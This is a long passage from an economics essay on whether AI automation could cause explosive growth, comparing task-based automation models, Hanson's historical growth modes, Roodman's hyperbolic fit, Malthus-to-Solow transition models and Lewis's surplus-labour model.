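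Jones and Tonetti then let automation and research speed each other up. When they assume machines improve at the historical pace for private business, annual growth in income per person rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. For 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or humans always do 3% of them.

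In this model, when machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Weak links therefore delay a takeover, but prevent it only if some of them are tasks that always need people. Jones (2026) likewise argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

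### The case for fast automation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use almost the same production function and get a far larger number. They suppose that AI makes output on most tasks practically unlimited but cannot do a fraction *f* of tasks. All the labour and capital from the automated tasks then moves to the remaining ones, and output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)). If AI automates 90% of tasks (*f* = 0.1) and the elasticity σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold.

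Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only tenfold for the same numbers. This is lower by a factor of exactly 1/*f* because the formula leaves out the movement of freed workers and equipment to other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is 27-fold with this movement and 2.7-fold without it. Assuming that they all move seems too optimistic over a few years, since an accountant does not quickly become an electrician, but assuming that none do is too pessimistic over decades.

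Bottlenecks also mean that automating the last tasks raises output the most. At an elasticity of 0.5 with full movement, automating the first 1% of all tasks raises output by 2%. Going from 10% of tasks left to 9% raises it by 23%, and going from 5% to 4% raises it by 56%. If machines took over 1% of the original tasks each year, growth would look ordinary for decades and then become very fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth above 30% a year as explosive. A hundredfold rise in output would meet that threshold if it took a decade (about 58% a year) but not if it took four (about 12% a year). They concede that long delays are possible, that nobody has good information about *f*, and that assuming unlimited machine output exaggerates the gain. If AI contributed at most nine times the existing inputs on each task, even full automation could raise output only tenfold. They consider it plausible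 that explosive growth would be blocked if a quarter of tasks remained human and the elasticity were one third. They call this argument for explosive growth less robust than their others, which rest on AI workers multiplying through investment and on AI speeding up research.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and a colleague (2026) concentrate on feedback loops in which better AI improves research in software, chips and everything else, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere produces infinite output within six years.

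That simulation sets the elasticity between tasks at one, which removes the bottlenecks under dispute. Their result that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth relies on the same assumption. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same research, and call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. They respond to Jones and Tonetti that when tasks are complements, adding more AI workers to the same tasks does less and less, but automating new tasks quickly enough can offset those diminishing returns.

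### How quickly tasks pass to machines

Both sides therefore accept that complements slow growth and that removing them restores it. They disagree about the automation rate, which is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Economists can at least try to measure this rate.

If machines are plentiful on the automated tasks and people can move to the remaining ones, the ceiling on output grows at the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For the ceiling to rise 30% a year, the automation rate has to be about 24% if σ is 0.1, 18% if it is 0.3, and 13% if it is 0.5. Disagreement about σ within this range therefore changes the required rate by less than a factor of two.

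Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American private business each year. By their estimate, machines did 33% of all tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. These shares imply a rate of about 1.6% a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7% from 2000 to 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

This record is also evidence against the assumption that machines will take over a steady percentage of the original tasks each year. The share of those tasks newly automated each year fell from about 0.9 percentage points before 1975 to 0.4 after 2000. The large gains at the end of Erdil and Besiroglu's path require this trend to reverse.

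Still, the measurements are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and judge when machines took them over, and they call the measurement "heroic". Halving the automation rate cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In their model, at σ = 0.3, growth eventually becomes explosive if the initial automation rate is above about 1.75%, and their estimate is just below that. At a rate slightly above 1.75%, growth would still accelerate very slowly, but at 4%, the computer industry's rate, it would become explosive within decades.

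The historical rate may be a poor guide to AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. In the fastest scenario the post cites from Jones's work, growth reaches 13% by then, slightly above the figure in the March version of the paper.

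The most direct evidence of faster automation comes from AI research. The length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. From this trend, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling set by human-only research tasks by 3.45 doublings, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. A return above one is enough for acceleration as far as this ceiling is concerned. The amount of useful work each chip can do is the tighter limit in 80% of simulations, and AI research progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of all simulations.

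Those simulations leave out shortages of computing for experiments, which could be another weak link. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. They found that the two were substitutes in one version of their model and complements in another. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a research note from an AI evaluation nonprofit, lists data, computing and experiments among the possible bottlenecks but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

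A high automation rate in AI research may not carry over to the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and faster coding does little to help with either. An estimate for the whole economy requires the rate at which machines take over tasks like these, weighted by what people earn from them. If that rate rose from 1.7% to 5% a year and stayed there, the ceiling on output would rise by about 7% a year at an elasticity of 0.3.

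## Checking the two-sector picture against the long record of world output

Hanson tested his growth modes by fitting curves to two million years of world output. His forecast of the next mode's doubling time changed considerably over several revisions of the paper. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) forecast between one month and four years. The May 2000 revision shortened this to weeks, and the abstract of a later version says "days, not years". The figures below come from the May 2000 revision.

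### How Hanson built the series

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population figures, using a linear relation between population growth and income per person that seems to hold when people are poor. Hanson kept De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced some speculative population figures published in 1960 with two newer estimates: about ten thousand people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The result is 54 data points, each giving the number of people that world output could support at subsistence.

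He then fitted three curves. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, and a CES combination of three exponentials had one of 1.7%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

Errors of 1.8% would be implausibly small for guesses about prehistory, so these are probably percentages of the logarithm of output. If so, when output is a billion subsistence incomes, a 1.8% error means being off by a factor of about 1.45, and a 10% error means being off by a factor of eight.

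| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Became largest (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Became largest (CES) | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

### Sharp and gradual transitions

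In a plain sum, where the old and new sectors don't affect each other, the new one takes about 6.3 of its own doublings to go from 10% to 90% of output if the old one barely grows. A direct transition from farming to a sector that doubles every 15 years would therefore take about 97 years. World growth sped up more gradually than that, so the sum needs the intermediate term with the 58-year doubling time. Hanson could not say what this term represented and thought it only served to slow the transition. Without it, the sum fitted visibly much worse.

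In the CES version, each transition has its own power, *a*, called ρ in the previous section. A power of 1 gives the plain sum, a higher power makes the transition sharper, and a lower one makes it more gradual.

With a power of 2.4, farming's weight in total growth rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, during which farming doubles 2.7 times. Industry, with a power of 0.094, takes about 430 years to make the same rise, from roughly 1806 to 2234, and doubles 68 times. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

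Hanson calls two modes complements whenever the power *a* is below 1, but the usual dividing line is an elasticity of substitution of one. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − *a*), so a power of 0.094 gives about 1.1. By that standard, farming and industry are just barely substitutes, which is why industry eventually takes over in this fit.

The farming power cannot be translated in this way, because a power of 2.4 gives an elasticity of −0.7, which is outside the range of an ordinary production function. In such a function, a mixture of two equally good methods produces at least as much as either method alone. With a power of 2.4, people who split their effort evenly between hunting and farming would get only two-thirds of what they would get from either alone. That could crudely describe two ways of life interfering with each other, but it does not measure how easily one can replace the other.

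### Problems with the industrial mode

In the CES fit, industry doesn't outweigh farming until 2020, long after factories transformed the rich countries. The date can be this late because the fit's industrial mode doubles output every 6.3 years, or 11.6% growth a year, which is much faster than the world economy has ever grown. The actual doubling time in 2000 was about 15 years, and Hanson attributes the difference to the world being in the middle of a long transition.

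The American record makes this hard to believe. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth, meanwhile, fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. The United States has long been near the economic frontier, and at these rates its total growth has stayed far below 11.6%.

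Growth since 2000 also counts against both fits. From 2000 to 2019, world output only doubled by Roodman's figures, while the CES curve rises about 2.7-fold and the plain sum about 2.4-fold. The hyperbola did worst, because it reaches infinite output in 2004.

Hanson ran a similar test, using only data up to 1900 to predict the following century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold, because it put the industrial transition at about 2060. Hanson still preferred the CES version, which has the same number of parameters and an 8.5% smaller squared error on the full data, but that is a weak reason to prefer it for forecasting.

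### A new mode that takes over in six years

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would resemble earlier ones in how much it sped up growth and how much the economy grew before it arrived. He also used an earlier reference point, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

In the CES version, each mode doubled about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This narrow range overstates the estimate's precision, because it rests on three ratios, one of which compares brains with human populations, and starts from the doubtful 6.3-year doubling time. The plain sum gives a range of about 2.6 weeks to four years.

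The date of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode adds as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the CES version puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings of the dominant mode itself instead gives 2067 and 2075.

Hanson illustrated such a transition with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and the same power as industry, 0.094. In his example the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% in 2041 and by less than 0.4% the year before. These are percentages of the growth rate, so growth of 6.1% a year would become about 6.5%. Starting from that point, the published parameters give the following path:

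| Years later | New mode's weight in growth | Doubling time of world output | Output relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 10.7 years | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 8.9 years | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.3 years | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.9 years | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.5 months | 3 |
| 5 | 27% | 8.5 weeks | 39 |
| 6 | 62% | 3.7 weeks | 40,000 |
| 7 | 88% | 2.6 weeks | 7 billion |

By 2047, Hanson says, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. The table reaches that point during the seventh year. (Its start is also gentler than Hanson's, with a lift of 1.4% in the year before.)

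The initial lift of 0.4 percentage points is too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations in growth. The lift passes the one-point threshold about eight months later, and the new mode reaches half the weight in growth five years after that. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, because output grows only about 1.6-fold in the four years before it first doubles within a single year.

A low power made industry's rise gradual, but a new mode this fast would arrive with little warning even at a low power. By Hanson's reasoning, the small beginnings of such a mode should be doubling every two weeks, but nothing in the economy has been growing that fast. His best candidate was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years. A mode that grew at that pace would still be dramatic, and Hanson notes that twenty doublings of two years each would take only forty years.

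### The case for continuous acceleration

The main rival explanation is that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, without separate modes, because more people have more ideas, which raise output and support still more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy.

Such growth is hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and the curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

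Roodman built a more careful version, in which random shocks can speed up or slow growth. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model fits the history well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. It also gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens. Roodman thinks the infinity may be a sign of much higher output, most plausibly through AI, or of instability and collapse, but he doesn't take it literally.

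He also objects that Hanson's fits, as sums of exponentials, assume every later revolution was already under way two million years ago but was too small to measure. The industrial term shows how strange this is. If it was worth a few billion subsistence incomes in 1903 and doubled every 15 years, it was worth less than one person's subsistence before about 1430, and almost nothing in prehistory.

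Hanson suggests, more plausibly, that a growth mode cannot begin until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. A foraging band, for example, could not have supported a steelworks. The fitted equations, however, contain no such threshold.

### How much the early data can settle

Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to support the claim that growth accelerated continuously. He traced the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same population source for this period, so the weakness also affects Hanson's farming mode.

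Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, largely accepted this point in the comments. In his arithmetic, the case for acceleration depends heavily on how much population grew between AD 1 and 1700. If it grew fivefold, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would imply 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. If it only doubled, the same rate would imply about 100-fold growth over those ten thousand years, which is quite possible without any acceleration.

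Garfinkel's regression on population before 1700 is similarly inconclusive. Its confidence interval for the effect of population size on growth runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. The interval includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of about one. Roodman replied that any value above zero still leads to infinity, and much of the interval is above zero.

Christiano's first remaining argument is that three exponentials need more parameters than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. His second is that growth has risen over several centuries since 1500, whereas an abrupt switch between modes would have produced a jump. Garfinkel answered that a real transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly around the world. He added that American crops such as potatoes and maize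 gave population a one-off boost in the same period.

Industry's uneven spread across regions could explain much of its low power. Suppose four regions of equal size are stagnant until each switches overnight to 3% growth, in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. World growth is then 0.75% just after 1800, 2.2% just after 1850 and 2.9% just after 1900. A curve fitted to the total would show a gradual transition, even though each region changed instantly. The 430 years from Hanson's world total is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long old and new methods coexist in one country.

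Different dates are probably only part of the explanation. The economic historian Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, describes a slow build-up within a single country, in which trade raised English wages well before coal mattered much, and high wages then encouraged labour-saving machines.

Garfinkel's case for distinct modes is that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, for example, and farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals. Christiano found this persuasive for the start of farming but not for industry. He argued that if many separate things changed, there has to be a reason they changed together, because otherwise growth would have risen smoothly. Garfinkel thought they did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has a satisfying explanation.

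The strongest statistical evidence for jumps comes from Roodman, and it is modest. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, output as high as the 1820 level had a probability of only about 10% under the model. He concluded that accelerations may well come in episodes.

Continuous acceleration fits the past century less well, because the growth rate stopped rising. One explanation, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman worked, is that after about 1880 richer people had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people with ideas. This is plausible, but it means the old trend cannot resume unless something else produces the ideas that those additional people would have had.

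The two views are more similar than they seem. Christiano suggested that world growth appears to jump when a smaller group outpaces everyone else and is still growing much faster than the world as a whole by the time it accounts for a large share of the world economy. This is the two-sector picture, and it doesn't require a fixed list of growth modes.

Cold Takes argues that an explosive acceleration this century is plausible on either view, though the case is somewhat weaker if growth came in separate modes, since nothing guarantees that the modes follow a pattern. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps should by themselves suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. Christiano would assign a significant probability of acceleration to each doubling of world output, reduced somewhat because growth has been sluggish for decades.

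## Finding the point at which the new technology becomes worth using

Roodman objected that Hanson's curves show industry already producing something in prehistory. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) avoids this problem with a model in which a new technology can improve for centuries while producing nothing, because the old one is still cheaper. (Gary Hansen is a different economist from Robin Hanson.) The numbers below come from this early version, and the final one appeared in 2002.

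### One product, two technologies

People in the model make a single good, and they can make it in two ways. The Malthus technology, which stands for family farms, needs land. The Solow technology, which stands for factories, does not. With the values that Hansen and Prescott chose, the two production functions are

*Y*_M = *A*_M × *K*_M^0.1 × *N*_M^0.6 × *L*^0.3

*Y*_S = *A*_S × *K*_S^0.4 × *N*_S^0.6

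where *K* is capital, *N* is workers, *L* is land and *A* is productivity. Each exponent is the share of income that goes to that input. The amount of land never changes, so doubling the workers and capital on farms raises farm output by only 62%. Doubling them in factories doubles factory output.

Each technology's productivity grows at its own fixed rate. On farms it rises 3.2% per 35-year generation, or 0.09% a year. Hansen and Prescott chose this rate so that income per person stays constant when population grows as fast as England's did before 1800. In factories productivity rises 51.8% per generation, or 1.2% a year. Because capital accumulates too, income per person eventually grows faster than productivity, at the pace of industrial countries after the Second World War.

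A firm opens a factory when a unit of output costs less to make than it sells for. If the good sells for 1, the wage is *w* and the rent on a unit of capital is *r*, this happens when

*A*_S > (*r*/0.4)^0.4 × (*w*/0.6)^0.6.

The right-hand side is the cost of the labour and capital that a factory needs, which depends only on what workers and capital earn on farms. The condition does not include the size of the factory sector, which is zero until the condition holds.

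### Why living standards stay flat

While farms are the only producers, population growth absorbs all the gains from better farming. Hansen and Prescott assume, following Malthus, that population grows faster when people are better off. If farm productivity rises 3.2% in a generation and population rises 11%, the fall in land per person exactly offsets the productivity gain, and wages stay constant. If population grew more slowly, people would get richer and have more children, and the reverse would happen if it grew faster. The economy therefore settles at population growth of 11% per generation, or about 0.3% a year.

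English wages broadly fit this account. The real wage in 1264 was the same as its average for 1750 to 1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below its trend and the real wage was more than 50% above normal. The model also predicts a rise, but a smaller one. With a land share of 0.3, losing a third of the population raises the wage by only about 18%, even if all the capital survives. Land may have mattered more in medieval England than a share of 0.3 implies.

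Progress in farming shows up in population. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, measures technological capability before 1800 by multiplying average income by the square root of population, so a fourfold rise in population at constant income counts as a doubling of capability. Progress in factory technology doesn't show up this way while nobody is using it to produce anything.

Constant wages also mean that the break-even threshold stays fixed while factory productivity rises towards it. At the model's rates, a unit made in a factory would cost 8.1 times its selling price 175 years before break-even, 3.5 times 105 years before, and 1.5 times one generation before. Factory output is zero on all three dates, so nobody could estimate the new sector's future from its share of output until break-even, even though the technology had been improving at a constant pace.

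The new technology doesn't have to improve faster than the old one to reach break-even. Lecture notes from HSE (2013), a Russian university, point out that the threshold is fixed, so any lasting improvement in the new technology eventually crosses it. The relative rates of improvement matter after that. If population stops growing, better farming can raise living standards again. In a version of the model without capital, factories stay ahead in the long run only if their productivity grows at least as fast as that of farms.

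### Three generations from farm to factory

Hansen and Prescott's simulation starts with an economy that has only farms. It stays that way for six periods of 35 years each. In the next period factories become profitable, and within three generations less than 1% of labour and capital remains in farming.

The speed follows from the production functions. When wages rise, farms cut workers until those who remain have enough land to be worth their pay. Land earns only 30% of farm income, so this takes a large cut. If the wage doubles while farm productivity and the rent on capital stay the same, farms employ only an eighth as many people. Meanwhile the population is growing, and the additional workers go into factories.

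Wages are constant before the transition and rise at an increasing rate after it, eventually by about 2% a year. Population growth also speeds up at first. Hansen and Prescott assume that it peaks, with the population doubling every 35 years, when living standards are twice their old level, and then falls to zero when they are 18 times that level. They took this pattern from data on world regions and do not explain why richer people have fewer children.

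In the model, land loses value relative to output, as it did in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990. But the model's land is worth far more than this before the transition, at about a quarter of a generation's output, or almost nine years of output.

Some people always farm, because if almost nobody did, one more farm worker would have so much land that farming would be profitable at any wage. The share of the workforce in farming approaches zero without reaching it, and the number of farm workers also falls. In the simple sum of two sectors, by contrast, the old sector keeps growing at its own pace because it loses no workers to the new one.

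The simulated transition is faster than England's was. In 1900 to 1909, about three generations after the usual starting date of 1800, agriculture still employed 10% of English workers, even though the country was importing three-quarters as much food as it produced. The simulated transition is so fast partly because farms and factories in the model make the same good, so buyers never need farm products specifically.

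### Dating the start from farm employment

Hansen and Prescott started their simulation with farms alone and compared the result with English history. In a St. Louis Fed article, *Agricultural Employment and the Economic Transition from Malthus to Solow*, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2026) instead use only recent figures for farm employment to estimate when the transition began.

They simplify the model by leaving out capital. A factory worker produces a fixed amount, which grows at a steady rate, and each additional farm worker adds less than the one before. Factories start up when a factory worker produces as much as the last worker added on the farms. From then on farms must match a steadily rising factory wage, and they can do so only by shedding workers. If productivity and population grow at constant rates, agriculture's share of employment, *h*, falls by a constant percentage each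 year. The start of the transition is then the date when the share was 100%:

start = current year − ln(*h*) / ln(1 − *d*),

where *d* is the yearly fall in the share. If 10% of workers are in farming and the share falls 3% a year, the transition began about 76 years ago.

In the same model, growth in income per person rises gradually from its old rate to the growth rate of factory productivity. The remaining gap shrinks each year by roughly the same percentage as the farm share. Employment therefore shifts before growth does, and when a tenth of the workers have left farming, at most a tenth of the eventual rise in growth has happened.

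This makes a test possible, because one can estimate the speed at which the gap closes separately from farm employment and from GDP per person. The longer version of the paper, *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025), reports both estimates for several dozen countries. The table converts some of these estimates into the number of years it takes to close half the gap.

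| Country | Estimated start | Yearly fall in farm share | Years to close half the gap (farm employment) | Years to close half the gap (GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1812 | 2.1% | 33 | about 230 |
| Switzerland | 1865 | 2.5% | 27 | 3 |
| Japan | 1874 | 2.5% | 28 | 29 |
| United States | 1875 | 3.1% | 22 | 30 |
| India | 1965 | 1.5% | 45 | 48 |
| China | 1977 | 3.2% | 22 | 41 |

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke call the fit remarkable, and it is for Japan and India. They describe the two British estimates as almost equal because the yearly coefficients are 0.979 and 0.997, but coefficients this close to one can mean very different speeds. The British GDP figures imply a transition about seven times as slow as the employment figures do.

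The starting dates are more convincing. Growth in both Britain and the United States was higher after the estimated date than before it, and the estimates were made without GDP data. The Japanese date is close to the Meiji restoration of 1868, which began the country's industrialisation. The French date of 1889, however, is decades too late for a leading industrial nation.

Each start date is better understood as the point where a modern trend line reaches a farm share of 100% than as the year people began to leave farming. Projecting the American rate of decline back to 1900 gives a farm share of 45%, fairly close to the actual 40%. Projecting the British rate back to the mid-1820s gives 76%, but only about a third of English workers were in agriculture then. The method also fails where the farm share has recently risen, because it puts the start in the future. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke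 left out eight such countries, including Uruguay.

### What these models leave unexplained

Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable", and in their model the assumptions guarantee it. They assume that factory productivity grows forever at a constant rate, while population growth keeps the threshold constant, so productivity must eventually pass the threshold.

The weak point is the assumption that a technology nobody uses improves at the pace of post-war industry. Extending that pace backwards would make factory technology in AD 1 about two billion times less productive than in 1800. If people improve a technology mainly by using it, progress before break-even could be very slow or stop, and the technology might never reach that point. The St. Louis Fed model has the same weakness, since both productivities and population grow at rates set outside the model.

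Policy can also change the break-even date. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions may explain why industry took off in England before China, where useful knowledge may have been greater. At the model's rate of progress, a policy that halved factory productivity would delay break-even by 58 years. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a long stagnation could end quickly than for predicting when it ends.

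### Other triggers

Robert Tamura's 2002 model also has two technologies but doesn't rely on productivity growth from outside the model. As Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke summarise it, people accumulate human capital, meaning skills and knowledge, which lowers the cost of trade until the economy switches from agriculture to industry. If that mechanism is right, skills and trading costs would help predict the switch, and a country with good factory designs could still be far from using them.

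Yang and Zhu (2013), in *Modernization of Agriculture and Long-Term Growth*, argue that the trigger for the transition lies in agriculture, the old sector. They object that models with only one good leave out food. In their model, everyone needs a fixed amount of food, so most people must keep farming however productive industry becomes. Industrial progress therefore makes manufactured goods cheaper but hardly raises incomes.

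That changes when farmers start buying what industry makes. A farmer can use only land and labour, or can add machinery and other industrial products. If these purchases make up a share *a* of the modern farm's costs, modern farming pays when their price, measured in farm goods, is no higher than

*a* × (1 − *a*)^((1 − *a*)/*a*).

Yang and Zhu set *a* at 0.4. With that value, a farmer who modernised would have 37% less left after paying for the purchases than one who kept to the old method if the price were twice the threshold, and 59% more if it were half the threshold.

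Three things changed in the English data at about the same time. The price of industrial goods relative to farm goods fell by more than half between the 1700s and the 1820s, then levelled off. The estimated proportion of farms with at least two kinds of machine rose from 2% in the 1810s to 85% in the 1880s. Income per person was flat until about 1820, but by the first decade of the twentieth century it was 1.88 times as high. Yang and Zhu argue that cheap industrial goods caused the other two changes. The levelling-off supports their argument, because in their model each further gain in industry leads more farmers to modernise, and these farmers' demand for industrial goods stops the price from falling until all farmers have modernised.

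Yang and Zhu chose the starting level of industrial productivity so that modernisation would begin in the 1820s, so that date is not independent evidence for their model. The length of the transition is a fairer test. It takes about eight decades in their simulation, which roughly matches the spread of machinery, though the evidence on machinery comes from advertisements for farm sales in selected regions. The model predicts that land rents fell for several decades after 1820, when they actually rose. Yang and Zhu suggest that rents rose because growing towns and industry needed land too.

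The difference between these triggers matters a good deal for an estimate. In Hansen and Prescott's model, growth starts once the new technology costs less to use than the old one. In Yang and Zhu's model, industry can improve for a century with little effect on incomes, until its products become cheap enough to change how the old sector works.

### Estimating the break-even date

An estimate of when a new sector will take over should therefore include its costs as well as its current size. If the new method's cost relative to the old one falls by a fraction *f* each year, then

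years to break-even = ln(new cost / old cost) / −ln(1 − *f*).

If a new method costs eight times as much as the old one and its relative cost falls 20% a year, it breaks even after about nine years. If its relative cost falls 10% a year, it takes about 20 years. As with the share formula, the rate of decline matters more than the starting point. Starting at 16 times the old cost instead of eight adds only three years in the faster case.

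The old method's cost can change too. In Hansen and Prescott's model it stays constant because population growth holds wages down, but where wages are rising, a labour-saving method breaks even sooner. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes land as the scarce input before industrialisation and labour as the bottleneck since. The factory's advantage was that it needed no land. A technology that needs little labour would have a similar advantage today, and its break-even point would depend mainly on wages.

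Real economies also have many break-even points. The old method is expensive for some uses and cheap for others, so the new one starts where it saves the most and spreads as its cost falls. If the old method's cost varies tenfold between uses and the new one's cost falls 20% a year, the first and last uses break even about ten years apart. A new sector with 1% of output might be near break-even in most of the economy, or it might already serve the few uses that suit it and be far too expensive for the rest. To distinguish these cases, we have to compare the costs of the two methods for each use.

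## Accounting for the new sector's workers

A new method that is cheaper than the old one still needs workers. In Hansen and Prescott's model, wages begin to rise once factories open. By contrast, Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954) describes poor, crowded countries where a modern sector could keep hiring without raising wages.

Such a country has a dual economy, in which a traditional and a modern sector coexist under different rules for employment and investment. Lewis's traditional sector includes small farmers, market traders with few customers, dockers waiting for odd jobs, and servants whom employers keep mainly for prestige. Many of them are surplus labour. In *A Theory of Surplus Labour*, Basu defines an economy as having surplus labour if some of its workers could leave their jobs without reducing total output. Lewis also counted women working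 at home and population growth as sources of workers for the modern sector. He thought a shortage of skilled workers would be temporary, because firms or governments would soon train more.

People won't leave a family farm to earn less than they already consume there, so traditional earnings set a floor for modern wages. Lewis wrote that modern wages were usually at least 30% higher than traditional earnings, partly because living in towns costs more.

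### From profit to jobs

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers. The traditional sector employs 900 of them, of whom 400 are surplus, and pays each 100 a year. Each modern job needs 500 of capital. It produces 230 a year and pays 130, leaving a profit of 100. Owners reinvest half their profits, so every ten modern jobs pay for one more each year.

| Year | Modern workers | Profits | Profits as a share of total output | Investment as a share of total output |
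|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 161 | 16,100 | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 259 | 25,900 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| 15 | 418 | 41,800 | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| 16.9 | 500 | 50,000 | 24.4% | 12.2% |

The last row is the turning point, when the surplus labour has run out and the modern sector has to pay rising wages to attract more workers. The table assumes that rents and taxes keep traditional earnings at 100 even as fewer people share the same farm output. Lewis says something like this happened in Japan, where farm productivity doubled between 1880 and 1910 but landlords and the state took much of the gain.

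Lewis considered the rise in saving, from 4% or 5% of national income to 12% or 15%, the central problem of development. He attributed it to profits becoming a larger part of national income, rather than to people becoming thriftier, because workers save little and landlords spend most of their rents.

Until the turning point, nearly all the benefit of technical progress also goes to profits. If output per modern worker rises by 10%, from 230 to 253, and the wage stays at 130, profits rise by 23% and the sector grows 12.3% a year instead of 10%. After the turning point, rising wages reduce profits. With output per worker at the original 230, a wage of 180 would halve profits and cut growth to 5%.

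The date of the turning point depends on the number of surplus workers for each modern worker:

years to the turning point = ln(1 + surplus workers / modern workers) / ln(1 + growth of modern employment).

With 200 surplus workers instead of 400, the modern sector absorbs them all after 11.5 years. Population growth delays this. If the workforce grows 2% a year and all the newcomers are surplus, the modern sector needs almost 26 years to absorb everyone, provided there is food for them.

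Wages can also rise while there is still surplus labour. The people who stay on the land may keep more of its output or learn better methods. Food may become more expensive as the towns grow, and workers in the modern sector may expect a higher standard of living. Employers can also hold wages down after the turning point by bringing in workers from poorer countries or investing there. A country's wages may therefore rise little after its turning point while its neighbours still have surplus labour.

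### Two turning points instead of one

Lewis was vague about why anyone would pay a farm worker who adds nothing to output. Gustav Ranis and John Fei gave a clearer rule in 1961, which Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, summarises: custom gives each farm worker the average product, however little one more worker adds. If that customary wage stays fixed as people leave, farming passes through three stages:

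1. **Departures cost nothing.** In the example, the first 400 workers can go without reducing the harvest.
2. **Departures cost some output, but less than the wage.** Suppose the next 200 workers each add something between 0 and 100. They still earn more than they produce, so farms have no reason to compete for them, but food becomes scarcer when they go.
3. **Farm workers produce more than the customary wage.** Farms must now compete with factories, and wages rise in both sectors.

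Modern employment would be 500 at the start of the second stage and 700 at the start of the third. At 10% growth, the sector would take only 3.5 years to get from one to the other, but higher food prices would probably slow it down. Two economists could disagree about whether a country has passed "the" turning point because one means the start of the second stage and the other means the start of the third.

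### Looking for surplus labour

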